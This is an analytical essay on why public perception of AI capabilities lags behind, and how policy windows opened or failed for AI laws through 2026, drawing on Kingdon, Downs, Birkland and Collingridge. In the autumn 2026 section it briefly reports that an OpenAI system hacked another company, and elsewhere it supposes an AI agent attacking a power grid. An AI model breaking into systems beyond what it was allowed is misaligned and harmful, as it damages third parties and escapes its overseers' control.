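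The public may also be resisting exaggeration. METR's 2025 trial is still the best evidence that people close to AI can overestimate it. Experienced programmers in the trial thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down. If professionals can be that wrong about AI's effect on their own work, outsiders have reason to distrust enthusiastic accounts from people who use it all day.

In the forum thread *wunan's shortform*, one commenter defended the insiders by arguing that most of the programmers had spent less than 50 hours with the tools, so the trial couldn't show how well people judge AI after months of practice. The reply was that Anthropic's staff are probably biased too, towards overrating the models they make. A stronger defence is that the trial tested tools from early 2025, and METR's later estimates suggested that newer ones saved time. But that doesn't show that users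 have become better at judging how much the tools help.

The industry's promise that 2025 would be "the year of agents" is a similar case. In October 2025, Karpathy said agents would take more like a decade. Willison objected that Karpathy had in mind something like an employee, able to learn on the job and use any program. By that definition the promise was premature, but Willison thought good coding agents had already arrived. People who heard the promise and expected a digital colleague were right to feel misled.

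On tests of what models can do, though, well-informed people have recently guessed too low. Cotra's forecast proved too low within weeks, METR's staff had not expected the acceleration they found, and Anthropic's public estimate of its own speed-up was lower than the evidence supported. The case that insiders overstate AI is therefore strongest for how much it helps with real work and how soon it will transform society, and weakest for measured performance on well-defined tasks. It is fair to say that public perception lags behind that measured performance.

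### Which gaps would close?

Outdated impressions of AI persist as long as AI keeps improving. If it stopped, they would disappear as people tried newer products. Suppose somebody tries the best model once a year and its time horizon doubles every six months. Her impression falls from 100% of the actual level to 25% before she tries again, and averages 54% over the year. These percentages repeat every year, but the gap in hours grows. If the true horizon is 12 hours, a year-old impression is 9 hours too low. A year later, a year-old impression is 36 hours too low. She could close most of the gap by trying new models more often or by learning to extrapolate.

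The gap in access to AI differs from the early gap in access to electricity. Axios notes that in 1930 nearly 90% of American urban homes had electricity, compared with about 10% of farms, and that federal loans later helped close the gap. A farmhouse stays connected once it is wired, but a person who gets access to a good AI model needs a new one within months and may not know what to do with it.

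Public perception also trails because companies see evidence of new abilities before the public does. The public learns about each ability when a company releases the model, but by then the company is testing the next one, so the gap persists. The delay could shrink if outside evaluators published sooner, or grow if companies kept more of their best models for themselves. Distrust of the companies' claims should fade if independent checks keep confirming them and deepen if they don't, but redactions slow either change because they leave outsiders with less to check.

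The gap caused by AI's uneven abilities should close if agents become useful for ordinary tasks. Karpathy relayed a suggestion that the agent OpenClaw caused such a stir because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest models. If progress stays concentrated in code and mathematics, most people will continue to see little of it. They may then be right about the AI they use but wrong about AI in general.

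Faulty inference may be the hardest cause to correct with more evidence, since people in the 2023 experiment kept expecting AI's abilities to be correlated after seeing that they weren't. But it would do less harm if AI stopped failing easy questions, because people would have fewer silly mistakes to generalise from.

Knowledge gaps sometimes close completely. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the Moon landing of July 1969 convinced people at every level of education that reaching the Moon was possible. They thought such cases were exceptional, because the media usually lose interest in a subject before the less informed have caught up, especially in science, where each new finding replaces the last. AI research produces new findings faster than the space programme did. Someone who finally hears that AI can write working software may be learning it just as reporters move on to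 a newer capability.

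## When do policy windows open, and what does the lag mean for them?

Even if everyone agreed about what AI can do, legislatures might not act. Many popular bills fail, and others pass quickly after years of neglect. The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people close to health and transport policy in Washington.

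### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon described three "streams" that run mostly separately. In the problem stream, people notice a condition and come to think the government should deal with it. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before any politician wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

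A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives a proposal an unusually good chance of being adopted. Someone still has to join the three streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They use their time, money or reputation to attach a favourite proposal to whatever problem is worrying officials. The window may close within months, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to agree, or lose office.

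One of Kingdon's cases is the health maintenance organisation, which provides medical care for a fixed, prepaid fee. Prepaid care had existed for decades when Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, pitched it to the Nixon administration in 1970. The cost of public health insurance was rising fast, and the administration wanted a health policy of its own. In 1973 Congress passed a law to promote these organisations, though nobody had discovered anything new about prepaid care.

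Beliefs about AI's capabilities mostly affect the problem stream, and they are only one part of that stream. A legislator can believe that AI can break into a bank and still think preventing this is the bank's responsibility. Another can want to restrict AI because of electricity prices, without any view on what it can do.

### Focusing events and fading attention

Sudden disasters can open a policy window. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden and rare, and either cause harm or reveal that worse harm is possible. Policymakers and the public learn of such an event at about the same time, so there is little lag between elites and everyone else in knowing that it happened. By contrast, the cryptography findings of 2026 created a lag, because officials learned the details and the public didn't.

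The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had failed for 14 years to agree on a law on oil spill cleanup, and Birkland credits outrage over the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock. According to a course summary of the book from MIT OpenCourseWare, the spill also showed that limits on companies' liability were far too low. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to less change, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

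*Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas. If an AI system stole some files or nearly caused an accident, the incident would probably resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez spill, because it would leave no visible damage like oil-covered birds for newspapers to photograph.

Attention also fades. The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For some time, only specialists care about a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution, realises what a solution would cost, gradually loses interest, and moves on to something else.

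Downs's main example was pollution. Gallup found that the share of Americans who ranked air and water pollution among the three problems most in need of government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. President Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency that December, and Congress passed major laws on air and water within two years. Downs expected public interest to decline, if more slowly than usual, but noted that institutions created at its peak tend to survive. The agency still exists, so a short policy window can have effects for decades if it creates a lasting institution.

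### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT reached politicians and the public at the same time in late 2022. It was an unusual focusing event because it hadn't hurt anyone. Concern about AI rose sharply over the next year, as did local officials' support for regulating it. Beliefs about what AI could do probably contributed, since people had just seen a machine write a passable essay.

Washington had a problem and a favourable political mood but hardly any finished proposals. In May 2023 Sam Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful models, but they had no bill to do so. That October, President Biden instead issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. An executive order doesn't need Congress, but the next president can cancel it, and Trump did so soon after returning to office. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for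 AI regulation* (2026), a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safety, but little came of it.

The European Union was better prepared because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. When ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to the existing bill, and they reached agreement in December 2023. Kingdon would have predicted this, but the comparison doesn't prove that having a bill ready made the difference, because Europe also has fewer large AI companies to object and more practice at regulating technology.

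### California tries twice

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test them for catastrophic risks, keep the ability to shut them down, and answer to the state's attorney general. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

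The case for SB 1047 rested largely on expert beliefs about future models, because no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. Concern was high, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Party politics can't explain the outcome, since a Democratic governor vetoed a Democratic senator's bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

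Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener built their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

AI had improved during that year, but the proposal had changed more obviously. SB 1047 would have made companies liable for doing their work badly, while SB 53 required them to disclose what they were doing. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic preferred disclosure at that stage. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might become dangerous, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law could easily have imposed useless paperwork and missed the main risks. Disclosure would produce evidence for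 a better law later.

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's RAISE Act came from Alex Bores, a computer scientist in the state assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

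These laws seem to have spread from one legislature to another. Once California had shown that a governor would sign such a bill and that the companies would stay, copying it was less risky. Mythos may have helped the Illinois bill, SB 315, which the governor signed three months after Anthropic announced the model. But Amodei dates Anthropic's support for the bill to early 2026, so it was probably already advancing before the announcement.

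No visible disaster preceded any of the three state laws. Democrats controlled the government in all three states, and Congress had not barred them from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

### Autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 Washington no longer lacked proposals for AI policy. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another proposal, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The heads of three leading laboratories had also published plans by July. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's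 role.

Then the company heads' appeal of 12 September made the problem much more prominent. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In November Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

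On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A week later, Amodei published a second set of proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators based inside the laboratories, government power to block training or releases, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

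The politics stream was the obstacle. ABC News reported that President Trump led the opposition to new limits, the Republican Speaker of the House mostly deferred to him, and Democrats pressed for action. Exceptions included the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation into OpenAI after its system hacked another company. The laboratories signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

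Eleven weeks is a short time, however. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months to pass, even though television had shown the ruined coastline and Congress had debated bills on the subject for over a decade. The window may still be open when the new Congress meets in January. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want strong rules but notes that a bill will have to survive a presidential veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. Londono sees this as a chance for a lighter law that both sides could accept.

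Beliefs about AI capabilities did more to open the policy window in autumn 2026 than in any earlier period. The company heads mainly feared that AI would soon speed up its own development, which nobody outside the laboratories could see happening. There had still been no visible disaster, and Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, told the Associated Press that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment."

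### Data centres

Voters did act that autumn, but on data centres. On 3 November 2026 they sided against the industry on nearly all of 41 local measures to restrict data centres in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. The industry's only win came in Harwood, North Dakota.

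All three streams met easily here. Residents could see the problem on their electricity bills, the proposal to restrict construction was simple, and no president could veto a local vote. They didn't need to understand measures of AI capability, such as time horizons, to oppose construction. Voters who think chatbots are useless have, if anything, a better reason to object to paying for their electricity.

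Opposition to new data centres also predates most of the year's alarming news about AI's abilities. In February and March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, according to a survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

Amodei, who runs a company that needs data centres, argues that hostility to them is largely an outlet for wider economic worries about AI. One poll gives this argument some support. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% of 1,007 likely voters chose a local ban on data centres over data centres with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to follow rules on safety, security, transparency and worker retraining. Those rules would not reduce local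 problems such as water use, so some people's objection must go beyond such problems, unless they simply preferred whichever option sounded more responsible. The respondents came from opt-in panels, which makes the exact figures less certain.

But people can worry about jobs without an accurate idea of what AI can do. The data-centre votes are the clearest evidence that people can organise against AI and win even when their understanding of it hasn't caught up.

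### How far AI moves while a law is in progress

A law goes out of date in the same way as a person's impression of AI. If *L* months pass between drafting it and the day it takes effect, an ability that doubles every *d* months grows in that time by a factor of

growth = 2^(L/d)

If AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every six months, then a law that takes 12 months to go from draft to enforcement will take effect when that horizon is four times as long as it was at drafting. If the law takes 18 months, the horizon will be eight times as long, though that doesn't mean AI will be eight times as dangerous.

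| Law | Introduced | In force | Months | Growth, doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 4× | 8× |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 13× | 45× |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | June 2023 | August 2025 | 26 | 20× | 91× |

The June 2023 date is when the European Parliament adopted its version of those rules.

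Perception lag adds to the legislative lag. If legislators start drafting only once they believe AI has an ability, and that takes *P* months, the exponent becomes (*P* + *L*)/*d*. With a perception lag of 12 months, a law that takes 18 months and a doubling time of six months, AI is 32 times as capable when the law takes effect as when the ability first appeared. Saving six months halves that number, whether officials notice sooner or vote faster.

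Amodei's own proposals went out of date quickly. In June, he wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, and argued that it was too early to design stricter measures. By the end of November, he also wanted the government to be able to block training, and a compulsory wait between models. Less than six months had passed, and Congress hadn't voted on either version.

The calculation can exaggerate the problem. Legislators can amend a bill late, as Wiener did when he added SB 53's disclosure rules in July 2025, less than six months before the law took effect. Some rules, such as a duty to publish a safety framework, also work whatever the model can do, though a list of specific tests may be useless in a year. According to an article on the legal site Lawfare, many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit later models.

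Governments can also move much faster in a crisis, and ABC News cites the financial crisis and Covid as examples. In 2008 Congress passed a bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. But the Dodd–Frank Act, which was meant to prevent another such crisis, took 22 months. Deegan, who modelled disaster policy at the State University of New York at Albany, describes a similar pattern, in which policy after extreme events often concentrates on response and relief and neglects preparation. If AI policy follows this pattern, governments could provide compensation within weeks of the first disaster but take another three or four doublings to make rules to prevent a second.

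### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Decades separated these two stages for cars, but with AI both may occur in the time a legislature needs to pass one bill. Control can also be lost suddenly, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

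In the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, nobody knows enough about a technology, but AI companies often know what a model can do months before everyone else. This perception lag means that some of the missing knowledge exists while control is still fairly easy, and evaluators or disclosure laws could reveal it. They would reveal only part of what is missing, because a laboratory can measure whether its model finds software flaws but not how criminals, banks and courts will respond.

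Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, and not depending on a technology so heavily that correction becomes impossible. Amodei similarly says that Anthropic supported disclosure laws, chip export controls and better data on jobs early on because these measures kept options open when stronger ones had no chance of passing.

### When should governments act?

Governments could act early based on what experts tell them, prepare bills and wait for a policy window, write laws that become stricter when AI reaches a certain level of capability, or try to help the public learn about AI faster.

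Acting early gives rules time to take effect before the danger arrives, but it also means relying on experts, whose record on AI is mixed. SB 1047 shows the political weakness of this approach, because its supporters had no harm to point to when companies complained about the cost.

Preparing bills in advance takes less effort, and Kingdon's successful advocates did it. The fourteen years of argument over oil spills gave Congress proposals to work from in 1989. But an AI bill would go out of date in that time, so somebody has to keep revising it as AI improves, without knowing whether a policy window will ever open.

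Legislators can avoid guessing a date by writing a law that takes effect when AI reaches a specified capability. Suppose they want mandatory testing to begin when agents can succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 hours. Starting from METR's May 2026 estimate of 12 hours, reaching that level would take 3.8 doublings, which is 23 months if each doubling takes six months and 13 months if each takes three and a half. A law with a start date fixed 18 months ahead would take effect about five months too early in the first case and five months too late in the second. A law with a capability trigger would take effect on time in both cases, provided that somebody could measure whether agents can complete month-long tasks.

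Nobody can yet reliably measure what an AI model is able to do. METR's tests stop giving good estimates once models can handle tasks that take people around 16 hours, and a company might test its models half-heartedly if a high score brought new obligations. Legislators have therefore preferred to use the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easier to check but is a poor measure of ability. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that one proposed cut-off of 10²⁵ operations is about a hundredth of what the leading models use. It would include many developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

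A low cut-off can be defended because developers keep learning to do more with less computing. If the amount needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years. It is probably best to keep revising the cut-off. Anthropic's framework would include a review of its criteria at least once a year and an eventual switch from measuring computing to measuring capability, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. California's SB 53 already requires a state department to recommend updates every year, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

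Review dates also matter for laws that restrict regulation. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would override state AI laws for three years. With a doubling every six months, that is enough time for six doublings, or a 64-fold increase.

The choice between acting at once and using a trigger depends heavily on how much legislators trust the experts. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and experts put the chance of one at 20%. A testing rule would prevent half of such catastrophes but do 10 units of harm itself. Acting at once would then prevent 10 units of harm on average (20% × 50% × 100) and cause 10, for no net benefit.

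Suppose the rule applies only if the dangerous ability appears, which happens in the same 20% of cases. Monitoring costs 1, and the trigger works in time four times out of five. On average, the rule then saves 8 and costs 3, a gain of 5. But if the chance of catastrophe is above 45%, acting at once does better, because the expected harm from the trigger's failures outweighs the savings from waiting. Waiting for a visible harm gains nothing if the first visible harm is the catastrophe.

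Helping the public learn faster, with demonstrations or free access to good agents, is the least direct way to get a law passed. People would have to try AI, change their beliefs, care about the result and then persuade a legislator. It would help most if public disbelief were holding legislators back, but polls suggest it isn't.

### Is public belief the real limit?

Most Americans already want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans and even 43% of people who expected AI's impact to be very positive. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails.

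The wording affects the size of the majority. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but the institute had told them that the standards would guard against bioweapons and loss of human control. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking. In a 2025 survey of all fifty states, reported by Stanford HAI, respondents answered a more neutral question about whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Only a plurality, 41%, said not far enough, while 27% said too far and about a third weren't sure.

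Congress has not acted on AI regulation despite public support, and low salience is a likely reason. Politicians lose little by ignoring a popular idea if nobody votes on it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight, which suggests that many voters don't yet see AI as a reason to choose between the parties. Americans may also doubt that a law would work. Only 31% trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country that Ipsos surveyed.

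AI may be becoming a more prominent political issue. Sanders told CNN that it had become a major campaign issue nationwide in the midterms, although much of that debate may have been about data centres and jobs. In June, 74% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Learning what AI can do might make people care more about it, so the two limits aren't fully separate. But the data-centre votes suggest that higher electricity bills make people care faster than a better understanding of AI agents does. Even strong public interest doesn't remove the president's veto, which a third of either chamber can sustain.

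### Whose word is it?

Acting on expert belief often means acting on what AI companies say, which can lead to accusations of regulatory capture. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's proposals would draw this accusation. Sacks made it against the latest version on 30 November, arguing that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell only one family of models, while companies that build many small custom models can't.

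The arithmetic behind this is sound. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. But a law can exempt small companies, as New York's does for those with revenue below $500 million. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a low computing threshold but weak against the state laws. VandeHei and Allen note safety advocates' reply that small models anyone can download and modify have their own risks.

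Distrust of the companies can also support regulation. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers of both parties tired of the companies' warnings. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary", while the Democrat Ro Khanna said nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. Khanna's distrust is a reason to pass a law written by someone other than the companies.

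Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden some state laws, a step the company had broadly opposed, and defined an AI catastrophe as one that caused at least 50 deaths. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June summary of Anthropic's framework, had said that any override should be "surgical" and leave matters such as child safety to the states. Curi reports that a senior Anthropic official later retracted parts of the draft bill, which made people in Washington trust the company less. Legislators who want to act early without relying on AI companies need evidence from others, such as evaluators the companies don't pay.

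### Rules for the wrong harm

A policy window opened by one harm tends to produce rules about that harm. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed a law about oil spills, which was reasonable because the next spill would be much like the last. AI's harms vary more. If the first major scandal involves a chatbot harming a child, Congress may require age checks and consider AI dealt with. Age checks might be good policy, but they would do nothing about an AI agent that attacks a power grid. By Downs's account, public interest would already be declining when someone proposed the next bill.

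The data-centre votes have a similar limitation. They affect where companies build, and a company that loses a vote in one town can apply in another, or abroad. If enough towns refuse, computing will become scarcer and AI may develop more slowly, which some of the voters would welcome. But the restrictions apply equally to data centres that screen mammograms and those that train dangerous models.

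Policy entrepreneurs can sometimes widen a window by attaching a broader proposal to a narrow scandal. After a serious AI-assisted hack, for instance, a senator with a prepared bill could argue for testing models for biological risks as well as cyber ones, on the grounds that the same evaluators could do both. Someone would need to have written the biological part before the hack, when few voters had any reason to ask for it.
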